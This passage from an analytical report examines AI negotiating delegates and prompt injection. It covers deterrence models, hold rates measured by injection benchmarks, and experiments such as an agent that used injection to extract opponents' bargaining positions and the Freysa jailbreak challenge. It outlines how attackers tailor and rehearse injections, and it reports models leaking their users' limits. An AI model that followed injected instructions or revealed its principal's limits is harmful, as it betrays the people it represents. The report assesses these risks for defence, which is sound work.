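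The truce is harder to keep when attack is easier, because the firms lose less by returning to conflict. The required discount factor rises to 78% when attack is four times as effective and falls to 56% when it is a quarter as effective. A truce that bans attack but allows protection is easier to keep. If each firm spends $200 per deal on robustness, and attack and defence are equally effective, a cheater can no longer be sure of success and the required discount factor falls from 64% to 48%. At $858, the firms no longer need the prospect of future deals to keep the truce, as long as each can see the other's spending.

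Undetected attacks weaken all of this. If a firm notices an attack only with probability *m*, the condition becomes

δ ≥ 9/(9 + 5*m*)

The required discount factor is 78% when 50% of attacks are detected, about 95% when 10% are, and about 99% when 2% are. The calculation also assumes that a cheater takes everything, which the victim would probably notice. A careful cheater might instead push the delegate into a deal that looks like ordinary hard bargaining. Taking an extra $2,000 with a 10% risk of detection is more tempting than taking an extra $5,000 with certain detection, and deterring the $2,000 attack requires a discount factor of about 88%.

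A firm can also suspect an attack that never happened, because its delegate sometimes makes a bad deal without being attacked. Suppose a firm raises the alarm after half of real attacks and 5% of honest deals, and every alarm brings permanent conflict. The required discount factor then rises to 83%. Even if both firms are patient enough and neither attacks, a false alarm ends the truce after 20 deals on average. With a discount factor of 95%, the truce is worth about $3,650 per deal instead of $5,000. If false alarms follow more than about 18% of honest deals, the truce fails however patient the firms are. Shorter punishments make each false alarm less harmful, but they also deter attacks less.

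When a firm deals with many others, it is harder to tell which of them attacked its delegate. A planted web page or document may manipulate the delegate without revealing who put it there. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. The defender can miss an attack, detect one that never happened or blame the wrong attacker. The paper cites the Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site for more than a year while the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage.

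In Baliga and colleagues' model, one attacker's aggression encourages the others. If one buyer is known to manipulate delegates, a seller who discovers an attack will suspect that buyer first, so every other buyer can attack with less fear of retaliation. A separate truce with each buyer is therefore less secure than the two-firm calculation suggests. Better monitoring can also weaken deterrence if it detects more attacks whose source is difficult to identify. Deterrence improves when the defender has fewer false alarms, or when it misses attacks it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party.

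Patience can undermine a truce if one successful attack brings a lasting advantage. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that players who care a great deal about the future may choose to fight now, because winning can weaken an opponent for years. In the delegate example, suppose a buyer who breaks the truce learns enough about the seller's delegate to make his attacks four times as effective in every later deal. He would then net about $4,960 per deal in the conflict, only about $40 less than under the truce, so he would keep the truce only if his discount factor were above 99%.

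## Measured hold rates of current models under repeated attempts

The breach rates so far have been hypothetical. The closest real figures come from tests of prompt injection, which AI developers report in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. These tests measure how often planted text makes an agent do something harmful, such as sending out private data or moving money, but they don't involve bargaining.

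### How testers measure success

Each test is a set of scenarios in which the agent has an ordinary task, such as summarising an inbox. The tester plants an attack in the material the agent reads and checks whether it makes the agent do something harmful. Testers usually make several attempts and report the probability that at least one succeeds. If that probability is 20% for 15 attempts, the hold rate against 15 attempts is 80%.

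Many of the attacks come from public competitions run by the security firm Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed one of these competitions in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Gray Swan selects attacks that worked on several models and tries them on new models.

It has built two benchmarks in this way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the older one, Agent Red Teaming (ART). Later Claude models resisted nearly everything in ART, so Anthropic moved to the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. In an indirect injection, the attack arrives in outside material rather than from the person who gives the agent its task.

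Other tests use an adaptive attacker, which revises its attacks based on the model's responses. Gray Swan's automated version gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Results depend heavily on how strong the attacker is. In one test, Opus 4.5 operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking, a setting that makes it reason at length before acting. The original attacker failed in every scenario, even with 200 attempts. Anthropic then obtained a stronger attacker from Gray Swan. It succeeded on 28.0% of first attempts and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

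### Measured curves and independent attempts

If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, an attacker would succeed within *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The table compares this prediction with published results. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The others come from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, the second of which also covers OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

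| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Prediction if independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface with safeguards | 9.7% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
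| Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The most resistant model from another developer in the Opus 5 comparison was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts.

The 63.0% for Opus 4.5 probably includes both direct attacks on the model and attacks hidden in outside material. Anthropic later reported 16.5% within 100 attempts for hidden attacks alone, after correcting grading errors. A buyer's messages to a delegate fall somewhere between the two kinds, because the buyer isn't the delegate's user but does talk to it directly.

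In every row, attackers succeed less often than they would if attempts were independent, even the adaptive attacker on the graphical interface, which might have been expected to improve with practice. This is probably because some scenarios, like some of the harmful requests described earlier, are much harder to break than others.

The Opus 4.5 figures are almost exactly what we would expect if 37% of scenarios never broke and attacks on the rest succeeded about 7.5% of the time. The attacker would then succeed on a single attempt 4.7% of the time on average, within 10 attempts 34% of the time, and within 100 attempts 63% of the time. This split between scenarios is close to the mix of breakable and unbreakable delegates in the earlier invented example.

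The fit doesn't prove that any scenario is unbreakable. If each of the hard 37% of scenarios gave way once in 10,000 attempts on average, the curve up to 100 attempts would look almost the same. But an attacker who made 10,000 attempts on each of those scenarios would break nearly two thirds of them.

Anthropic's counts of broken scenarios show more directly that the odds of a successful attack differ between scenarios. When Opus 5 operated a graphical interface, the adaptive attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. If the odds had been equal everywhere, at least one attempt would have succeeded in about nine scenarios. The attacker broke only one, where about 7.5% of its attempts worked. A test of Opus 4.8 using a web browser included ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and 31.5% of the attempts succeeded. Equal odds would have led to about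 126 broken scenarios, but only 81 were broken.

A seller therefore learns little from an average breach rate. In the illustration, a delegate resists all 20 attempts almost every time in a hard scenario, but 21% of the time in an easy one. The seller needs to know which kind of scenario its negotiation resembles.

For the most resistant models, the gap between measured success rates and those expected from independent attempts almost disappears. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time within one attempt, 0.7% within 10 and 1.0% within 15. The one-attempt figure comes from five successes in about 7,100 runs, or 0.07%. If attempts were independent, that rate would give 1.0% within 15 attempts. The scenarios still differ in difficulty, since attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time on graphical interfaces,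 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when the agent used other software tools. But when success is this rare, 15 attempts are too few for attackers to succeed in most of the easier scenarios, so the curve looks the same whether or not the scenarios differ.

Taken at face value, these rates would make a large difference to the seller's earnings in the machine example. Suppose the seller makes an open $9,000 demand, the delegate fails by capture, and the buyer can make 15 attempts. The seller would average $7,200 with GPT-5.6 Sol's hold rate of 80%, and $8,820 with Opus 5's 98%. If the buyer could make 100 attempts on a delegate with Opus 4.5's hold rate of 37%, the seller would average $3,330, less than the $5,000 it would get without a delegate.

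### How much the results depend on the test

The same model can resist manipulation well in one kind of task and poorly in another. The adaptive attacker never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in coding, even with 200 attempts per scenario, but it succeeded in most graphical-interface scenarios. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45% of the time in coding and 29.7% of the time in a browser. The ranking of models also changes with the task. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded less often against Sonnet 5 than Opus 5 in a browser (0.93% of attempts versus 3.70%) but more often on a graphical interface (2.25% versus 0.54%).

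Extended thinking doesn't help consistently either. It lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but in a browser the rate was higher with extended thinking (31.5%) than without it (17.8%).

Gray Swan also ran a week-long contest with prizes for attacking models live. Anthropic reports that 0.19% of attacks on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 succeeded, compared with 3.08% on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 14.29% on the weakest model. But professional attackers succeeded in 31.5% of browser attempts against Opus 4.8. The contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, and the contest figure counts every valid attempt, regardless of quality. The browser test used high-quality attacks, and only in scenarios where the agent was sure to see them.

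Results can also change when testers update a benchmark. Between the July and September system cards, the IPI benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. The attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% for Opus 5 and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude Fable 5. The 2.8% figure comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

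The coding results for Opus 5 changed even more. In July, the adaptive attacker succeeded on 0.56% of attempts and broke 13 of 40 scenarios. In September, it succeeded on 2.68% and broke 27. One possible cause is that Anthropic ran the test for the first time with the filters that block dangerous requests left on. These filters can hand a request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Attacks succeeded on 0.45% of coding attempts against Mythos 5 in July, when no messages were handed over to another model, and on 9.70% against Fable 5 in September, when some were. The handover may explain the difference, but Anthropic found that it did not weaken its models on the IPI benchmark. A seller whose delegate passes some messages to a cheaper or older model should test that model too.

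Other developers have published less. In a comparison of documents available in spring 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks arriving through connected services. Google claimed better resistance but gave no rate. Meta reported that its protective software cut the success rate of attacks on a public benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. None of the three showed how the success rate grows with repeated attempts, so a seller could not use these documents to calculate a hold rate for a long negotiation.

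### What the tests may get wrong about a negotiating delegate

Tests that replay a fixed list of attacks probably overstate hold rates. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. It also excludes models that contestants attacked in the original competition from its indirect prompt injection comparisons, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. A buyer who finds out which model the seller uses can tailor attacks in the same way. Gray Swan's selection biases the rates downward, because it keeps only attacks that work on many models, which are probably better than a typical buyer's first idea.

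The adaptive tests may understate hold rates. The automated attacker practises on the same scenarios in which it is later scored, and nobody ends the session after a suspicious failure. A real buyer usually can't see the seller's mandate and may be caught after a few attempts. Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in real use for similar reasons. But a buyer who can rent the same model could write his own mandate and rehearse against it, which would give him some of the automated attacker's advantage.

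Most of the detailed figures come from companies testing their own models or paying others to do it. Developers have an incentive to choose tests that suit their products, which would make hold rates look too high. Anthropic has published some unflattering results, including the 31.5% for Opus 4.8, so the bias may be modest. Comparisons between companies are less certain. Gray Swan has tested Claude models without protections aimed specifically at prompt injection, but it tests other developers' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. This would tend to favour the other developers.

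Low attack success rates with safeguards on don't show that a model will always hold. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, improved safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. With the strongest safeguards, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real use, zero in 129 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. In coding, filters reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 of 40 scenarios.

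A seller may not have these safeguards. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic's best browser figures apply to its own products, and firms that build their own agents on the model do not get the same protection. The filters also screen for hidden instructions and dangerous actions, but a false story about a rival offer looks like ordinary bargaining, and signing a contract is part of the delegate's job. The figures measured with safeguards would therefore probably overstate a delegate's hold rate by more than those measured without them.

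The most serious gap is that no benchmark includes a counterpart who bargains for money. The IPI scenarios test whether an agent will do something harmful and irreversible, such as destroying data or leaking private files, and models have good reason to be wary of such requests from strangers. A delegate that accepts $5,000 instead of $9,000 doesn't appear to do harm and may even seem reasonable, which also suggests that the benchmarks overstate the hold rate. On the other hand, a price limit is short and clear, so a model might keep to it more reliably than it recognises a disguised instruction in a long web page.

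Models may also become easier to manipulate over the course of a conversation. VentureBeat reports an independent test of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo in which attacks on the model's general safety rules succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in exchanges of several messages. Those attackers wanted forbidden content rather than a better price, but negotiations also usually take several messages. Most of the tests above plant an attack in material that the agent reads while working for someone else, so they may miss much of the risk for a delegate that has to answer the buyer each time.

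A benchmark also fixes the number of attempts in advance, whereas a buyer decides for himself when to stop. A hold rate measured over 15 attempts overstates how well the delegate will resist a buyer who can easily make many more without being caught, and understates it if the delegate breaks off talks after two suspicious messages.

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quoted the Opus 5 results and wrote that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it "in specific cases". These benchmarks don't cover price negotiation, so a seller who uses Opus 5 would be wise to treat its hold rates of 95% to 98% against 15 attempts as optimistic until they have tested the delegate with its actual mandate. Those tests should also include honest buyers, to check whether the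 delegate departs from its mandate unprovoked.

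## Negotiation experiments in which agents pressure or inject one another

A few recent experiments come closer to real bargaining than the security benchmarks do. They put two agents in a negotiation or a simple game about money and let at least one pressure or manipulate the other.

### The MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent ran on the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, so only their instructions differed. Each agent negotiated with every other over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. In the chair sale, the two sides could only divide a fixed gain, while in the other two they could also increase the total by trading concessions on different issues. The organisers scored each agent on the value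 it claimed for itself, the total value of its deals, the number of turns it needed and the rating its opponents gave it afterwards.

An agent called Inject+Voss claimed more value for itself than any other agent. It used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then offered worse terms than it had revealed, Inject+Voss pressed for better ones with a technique from the negotiation trainer Chris Voss. This could work without the opponent breaking its mandate, as long as the opponent revealed how far the mandate would let it go.

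However, the ranking combines the effects of the injection and the bargaining technique, and it doesn't show how many opponents gave their positions away, so first place can't be read as a breach rate.

Inject+Voss did not win overall, because its opponents' ratings put it among the worst 4% of agents. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about the later published version of the study, names NegoMate as the overall winner. NegoMate's instructions made it work out its objectives, limits and the other side's likely priorities before each negotiation. They also included safeguards meant to keep opponents from seeing these plans. NegoMate reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, compared with about 68% for all agents in the chair sale, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

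A buyer who wants one used machine has little reason to care what the seller thinks of him, so the ranking by value claimed matters more to him than the overall ranking. A bad rating could do more harm between firms that trade regularly. Vaccaro and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.54) between the ratings that AI agents gave and those that people gave.

NegoMate's victory is weak evidence that its safeguards worked. The rankings average over all opponents, and if only a few of them used injection, the safeguards can't have changed the average much.

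The competition also tested an old model. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) summarises results from Magentic Marketplace, an earlier Microsoft simulation of a market run by AI agents. GPT-4o and two small open models were significantly vulnerable to prompt injection, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. An attack like the one in the MIT competition would therefore probably work less often against a strong current model in a two-sided negotiation, but it would still be a risk for a seller who uses a small, cheap model as its delegate. When Microsoft later tested larger networks of agents, even GPT-5 struggled, and single malicious messages spread through more than 100 agents.

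### Keeping the limit but giving it away

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) uses SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the test of personal agents described earlier, to measure separately how often agents break a price limit and how often they reveal it. The benchmark's 252 situations include refunds, medical bills and private sales, and each comes in seven versions that differ only in the counterpart's tactics. A fixed program controls the counterpart's concessions, so every model faces the same opponent.

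Liu tested 17 open-weight models on 1,435 scenarios each. In the prompt-injection versions, the counterpart's message contained an instruction either to reveal the user's identity details or to accept an offer that the agent should first have checked with its user. The models followed the instruction in 5% to 57% of these episodes.

When the counterpart used injection, the share of episodes with at least one breach of duty was 16 percentage points higher than when it cooperated in the same situation, and the share in which the agent represented its user without fault was 12 points lower. Asking for private information on a pretext raised the breach share by 4 points. False deadlines and invented legal limits made no measurable difference. Injection was the most effective tactic on average, but it was not the most effective against 9 of the 17 models.

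The table shows seven of the models. The last three columns cover all seven versions of each situation.

| Model | Followed an injected instruction | Revealed the user's limit | Agreed to terms below the limit | Represented the user without fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 25% | 2% | 1% | 75% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 49% | 48% | 1% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30% | 18% | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57% | 40% | 4% | 30% |
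| Gemma-4-E2B | 5% | 32% | 6% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 15% | 2% | 26% | 7% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 40% | 80% | 3% | 6% |

All but the two smallest Qwen models agreed to terms below the user's limit in at most 6% of episodes. This supports the earlier suggestion that a price limit is relatively easy for a model to keep. These figures make the weaker models look somewhat better than they are, because an agent that reaches no deal can't accept a bad one. Nemotron reached a deal in only 44% of episodes, and about 7% of those deals were below the limit.

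The same models were much worse at keeping the limit secret, and all but one revealed it more often than they broke it. A seller who checked only the final prices would miss most of these failures, because a deal at exactly the limit looks as if the model followed its instructions.

To estimate the loss from disclosure, Liu wrote an agent that follows fixed rules instead of using a language model. It obtained 0.70 of the surplus that the best faithful agent could have won. Adding one sentence that stated the user's limit cut this to 0. That result is a worst case because the benchmark's deliberately harsh counterpart guarantees it.

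Two language models lost less when Liu added a similar sentence to their first message. In scenarios where a model reached a deal with and without the sentence, and had kept the limit secret without it, adding the sentence reduced the model's surplus by about 0.3. The sentence also lowered the deal rate by 11 percentage points for one model and 18 for the other.

The benchmark's injections were requests for identity details or an acceptance. They made disclosure of the limit only 3 points more likely, so they do not account for these losses. An injection requesting the limit itself, like the one in the MIT competition, could cause the user much larger losses.

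### What a delegate doesn't know, it can't reveal

In the machine example, where the sale creates $10,000 in gains, both sides know that the seller would accept $40,000, so the delegate has no secret to reveal. Suppose instead that the delegate knows this figure and the buyer doesn't. If the delegate reveals it and the buyer exploits it fully, a seller who would otherwise get half of the gains loses all $5,000. The seller loses $100 on average if the delegate reveals the figure 2% of the time, and $4,000 if it does so 80% of the time.

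The seller can avoid the loss by not telling the delegate about the $40,000. To hold out for $9,000 of the gains, the delegate only needs to know that it may not sell below $49,000. If the buyer extracts that number, he learns that the delegate will refuse anything less, which is what the seller wants him to believe. The counterpart in Liu's benchmark would respond by offering $49,000.

Disclosure is therefore much less dangerous for a delegate that serves as a commitment than for one that has been told its principal's true limit. But withholding that limit has a drawback. If the machine is worth only $47,000 to the buyer, the delegate will turn down a sale that would have earned the seller $7,000. Letting the delegate ask for new instructions would avoid this but would weaken the commitment, as before.

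A program that checks contracts cannot prevent disclosures. Liu added such a program to one model, Qwen3.5-9B. It stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but had no effect on what the model revealed, because the program did not read the messages. Protective instructions from another benchmark reduced breaches, but they also cut the share of episodes that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%.

Some failures occurred without an attacker. In 30% of situations, the user tightened the limit partway through the talks. Of the agreements the models reached after the change, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. A seller who changes the limit during a negotiation therefore needs to check that the delegate is using the new one.

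The results come from invented scenarios and from models with at most 120 billion parameters. Liu also switched off extended reasoning where possible. The most resistant commercial models, which Liu did not test, might do much better, given how rarely they follow injected instructions in security benchmarks.

### The agent that asks and the agent that holds

Knowing how much the result depends on the manipulator and how much on the target helps a buyer decide whether better manipulation is worth paying for. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, measured this in a round-robin tournament of 1,049 games between 15 agents.

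In each game, one agent (the holder) starts with $100 and is told to keep as much of it as possible. The other (the asker) tries to raise money for a cause. Each agent gets up to ten turns. The asker may appeal to emotion, urgency or logic, but the rules forbid threats, coercion and deception. Every agent plays both roles against every other agent, so the tournament can distinguish an asker's persuasiveness from a holder's generosity.

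The holder's identity explained 47% of the variance in the amounts transferred, and the asker's identity explained 2%. Changing the holder moved the average transfer by as much as 84% of the money, and changing the asker by at most 25%. Much of this difference came from three holders that rarely gave anything away and two agents that Sadab and colleagues had trained to persuade. Without them, the holder explained 22% and the asker 4%, and this smaller gap is probably a better guide to ordinary models.

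Generally capable agents were not always firm holders. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the better askers, yet it gave away 30% of its money as a holder. GPT-5.4 gave away 12%, and Grok 4.1 Fast gave away nothing. Across all 15 agents, success in one role did not predict success in the other, so a seller cannot judge how firm a delegate is from how well it persuades.

The first reply was more informative. Holders that refused the opening request more often tended to lose less over whole games, with a rank correlation of −0.73. Holders whose first concession exceeded $50 went on to give away everything 95% of the time. Sadab and colleagues estimate that about 20 opening requests can rank agents almost as well as a full tournament. This gives sellers a quick first test of a delegate's resistance to persuasion, but not to injection.

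### Training each side

Sadab and colleagues then trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, one for each role. The asker learned from strong askers' successful games, and the holder learned from games in which strong holders had lost nothing.

Against two other models, the trained asker took 68.0% of the money, up from 43.6%. The 95% confidence interval for this gain of about 24 percentage points is wide, from about 9 to 40 points, and an earlier, smaller run found a gain of 15 points that could have been due to chance. Training the holder had a far larger effect, cutting the share given away from 94.8% to 1.0%.

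The two training results came from games against different opponents, so they aren't directly comparable. The next table avoids this problem by pairing trained and untrained copies of the same model. It shows the share of the money that the asker took.

| | Untrained holder | Trained holder |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained asker | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained asker | 99.0% | 2.1% |

Suppose training costs each side the equivalent of $5 per $100 game. The holder gains at least $90.60 from training whatever the asker does, so the holder would train. The asker would gain $8.40 from training if the holder were untrained, but only $2.10 if the holder is trained. That is less than the $5 cost, so the asker would not train.

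This arithmetic exaggerates the difference, because the untrained holder gave away so much that the asker had almost nothing left to gain. Against the two other models, the asker gained about $24 per game and would have paid for training. The table does show that persuasion training that works against weak holders may be worth very little against a strong one.

Training an agent to persuade can also weaken its resistance. After Sadab and colleagues trained a slightly larger model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 persuasive dialogues, the share of its money that it gave away as a holder rose from 12% to 84%. The dialogues contained almost no refusals, which may explain the change.

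The trained model gained little in return. As an asker, it took about 20% of the money, compared with 9% before training, but technical faults had ended half of the untrained model's games in that role with no transfer. Without those games, the untrained model took about 18%. In the contest model of two delegates, firms buy attack and defence separately, but a firm that trains one delegate for both may weaken its defence while spending on attack.

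### Does this undercut the case for manipulation?

For several reasons, the tournament doesn't contradict the contest model, in which attack is worth at least as much as defence at the margin. The two may seem to conflict because a buyer might conclude from the tournament that he should not spend money on attacking the seller's delegate.

Variance shares measure how much the existing agents differ, not what extra spending would achieve. If all 15 askers use similar methods with similar skill, the asker's identity will explain little of the variance even if a new method would work much better. The askers here had nearly the same instructions, and most relied on rapport and emotional appeals. When Sadab and colleagues changed whether the asker appealed for one person or a group, the messages changed considerably but the amounts transferred did not. They warn that more varied or optimised askers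 might account for more of the result.

The rules also barred an asker from lying about a rival offer, threatening to walk away or injecting an instruction, which are the methods a dishonest buyer would be most likely to use. In the MIT competition, the warmth and dominance of an agent's instructions together explained only about 0.2% of the variance in the value it claimed in the chair sale, yet the agent that used injection came first for value claimed. Ordinary style and manipulation can have very different effects, so evidence about one is a poor guide to the other.

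The holder also has the advantage that it loses nothing by refusing in this game, because it keeps its $100 if no money changes hands. But a seller who refuses every offer keeps a machine worth $40,000 to it and loses the gains from trade. Liu's benchmark included a rule-based agent that never conceded, and the counterpart walked away in 97% of scenarios. Training a delegate to refuse everything would therefore be much less valuable in the machine sale than in the tournament.

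The tournament weakens the case for paying for a more persuasive agent when the other side has a well-trained holder, but it doesn't establish how valuable injection and deception are. Models differ greatly in how often they follow injected instructions, so the choice of delegate probably matters against those attacks too. Liu's benchmark used a fixed set of injections, however, so it can't show how much a better attacker would gain.

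### False signals and absurd stories

A buyer can also influence a delegate without giving it any instruction, by changing what it believes about the market.

In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) simulated a market where two or three competing firms let language models set their prices. One firm could reformat the numbers, reorder the prices or add a sentence of commentary in the market information that a rival's agent received, but it could not tell the agent what to charge. The agent already had the figures that determined demand, so the commentary should have made no difference.

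A gloomy comment about the market sharply reduced profits. Lee and Park measure profit on an index where 0 is the average profit under ordinary competition and 1 is the profit that firms would earn if they set prices jointly. With two firms, the comment lowered the index from 0.61 to −1.88 for GPT-4o and from 0.72 to −0.41 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Under their demand formula, zero profit is at about −1.9, so the comment wiped out almost all profit in the GPT-4o market. For one smaller model, Gemma-9B, the index fell to −3.84, which means the firms were selling below cost.

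Tests on three small models checked whether any added text would have the same effect. A neutral sentence made no significant difference in any of nine comparisons, while the gloomy comment significantly lowered profits in all three models. Larger models were not always more resistant. Among the Qwen models, the effect was larger at 14 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and smaller at 32 and 72 billion.

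The attacker probably cut its own profit along with its rival's. The index averages the profits of all the firms, so it doesn't measure the attacker's own result, but with two firms the attacker's price moved 83% to 99% as much as the target's. In the machine example, by contrast, every dollar the seller concedes goes to the buyer.

Lee and Park also tested two defences. The first deleted the commentary before the agent saw it, which raised the GPT-4o index to 0.08, still well below 0.61. Deletion would also remove honest information, which a delegate in a real market may need. The second combined extra instructions with a program that enforced price limits, including a floor at cost. It raised the index only to −1.60 for GPT-4o, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it lowered the index from −0.41 to −1.09.

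A price floor set at cost prevents a loss on each sale but lets a manipulator take all of the profit. In the machine example, such a floor would be a program that blocks contracts below $40,000 even though the seller wants $49,000.

Microsoft's later experiments used stories that a human negotiator would probably dismiss. Huang and colleagues gave a seller ten units of a product and a buyer $30 to spend. The seller valued each unit at $4, and the buyer valued each at $8. GPT-5.1 played both sides. In 1,000 rounds without special strategies, both sides benefited every time.

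The researchers then had a language model generate about 30,000 buyer strategies from 2,500 Wikipedia articles on mostly unrelated subjects. In some talks using these strategies, the seller accepted less than $4, even though aggressive demands and emotional appeals often failed. Huang and colleagues suggest that models are less prepared for strategies that would work on almost nobody because developers train and test them mainly against manipulation that works on people.

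This matters when a buyer decides how much to spend. If few strategies work, a buyer gains little by picking one at random, but he could find those few by rehearsing against the same model. The 15 askers in the round-robin had no chance to search this way. But the experiment gave special strategies only to the buyer, so it doesn't show how well a seller could protect itself by running the same search first.

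### Training against a hostile counterpart

Pressure in negotiations is often simpler than this, and a seller may plead, insult the buyer or refuse to move. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested whether training helps a buyer's agent cope with such tactics. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding it for good results. The agent's reward was the share of the available surplus that the buyer obtained. It received nothing for a failed negotiation and a large penalty for offering more than its budget.

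After training on 802 products, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model offered more than its budget in 0.1% of negotiations over 128 other products, down from about 10% before training. Training made the agent much better at keeping to a limit while still making offers and concessions, which is more relevant to a delegate than learning to refuse every request. However, the seller wasn't using prompt injection to push the agent over its budget.

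The table compares the average reward with that of GPT-5.4 in its high-reasoning setting. The first row uses a seller with no special personality.

| Seller | Trained agent | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Begging barely changed either agent's reward. Insults lowered both agents' rewards, and a seller who refused nearly every offer left them with almost nothing. The trained agent did better in every case, but its skill gained it far less against an unyielding seller than against a neutral one. This is consistent with Schelling's point that being unable to concede can be an advantage. The rewards alone don't show how much the seller gained, because they also fall when there is no deal.

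Firm bargaining led to failed negotiations during training. After about 12 rounds of training, the buyer had learned to open with very low offers, and for a while the seller kept walking away. The share of successful negotiations fell to its lowest point before the buyer learned to moderate its offers. A failed negotiation earned a lower reward than a modest deal, so the buyer had a reason to compromise. A seller who trains a delegate only to resist manipulation would give it no such reason.

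Liu and colleagues trained only the buyer, while the hostile sellers followed fixed instructions. A seller trained against the improved buyer might have found better ways to apply pressure, or learned when to stop refusing. The trained buyer did keep much of its advantage against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller it had not faced in training. It earned an average reward of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer.

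### Can both sides attack and defend?

None of these studies gives both sides a budget to divide between attacking the other's delegate and protecting their own. The MIT competition comes closest in the strategies it allowed. Participants could write both injection attacks and safeguards into their instructions, then revise those instructions after seeing the results of a preliminary round. But they had no attack budget to ration and could not retrain the model, and the final scores also rewarded pleasing the opponent.

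The round-robin comes closest to measuring investment, because it pairs trained and untrained agents on both sides. But each agent had only one role in a game. The holder could protect its money but not win any, and the asker had nothing to lose, so neither had to choose between investing in attack and investing in defence.

Lee and Park wrote three comments adapted to one of the defences and tried them on three models, but none lowered average profits more than the original gloomy comment did. The defender couldn't respond in turn, and the attacker didn't search for more effective comments.

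A direct test would pair two delegates whose mandates conflict. Each principal would get the same budget, which it could spend on stronger safeguards, rehearsing attacks or neither, and would keep what was left. The experimenters would record how often each delegate resisted manipulation, what it revealed and how often the talks broke down. They could then make attacks cheaper and repeat the experiment.

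Such a test could show whether the two sides spend more on attack than on defence, as the contest model predicts. It could also test the model's least intuitive result, that two principals with greedy mandates are both better off when their delegates are easier to manipulate. To test this second result, the experiment would have to let the principals bargain again after a release and hold them to whatever a captured delegate had signed.

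## Deployed agents and whether a manipulated deal stands

In most of the experiments above, manipulators lost nothing when an attempt failed. In November 2024, members of the public paid real money for each message they sent to an AI agent called Freysa. Its developers had put it in charge of a pool of cryptocurrency and told it never to transfer the money. Whoever got it to release the pool could keep the money.

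### The market for attempts on Freysa

The agent refused 481 times and gave way on the 482nd attempt. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) and Willison's *0xfreysa/agent* both report 195 players. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* puts the last fee at $449.22 and the prize at $47,316.05, while Willison gives $444.36 and about $45,000. Players paid in the cryptocurrency ether, so the exchange rate may explain the differences.

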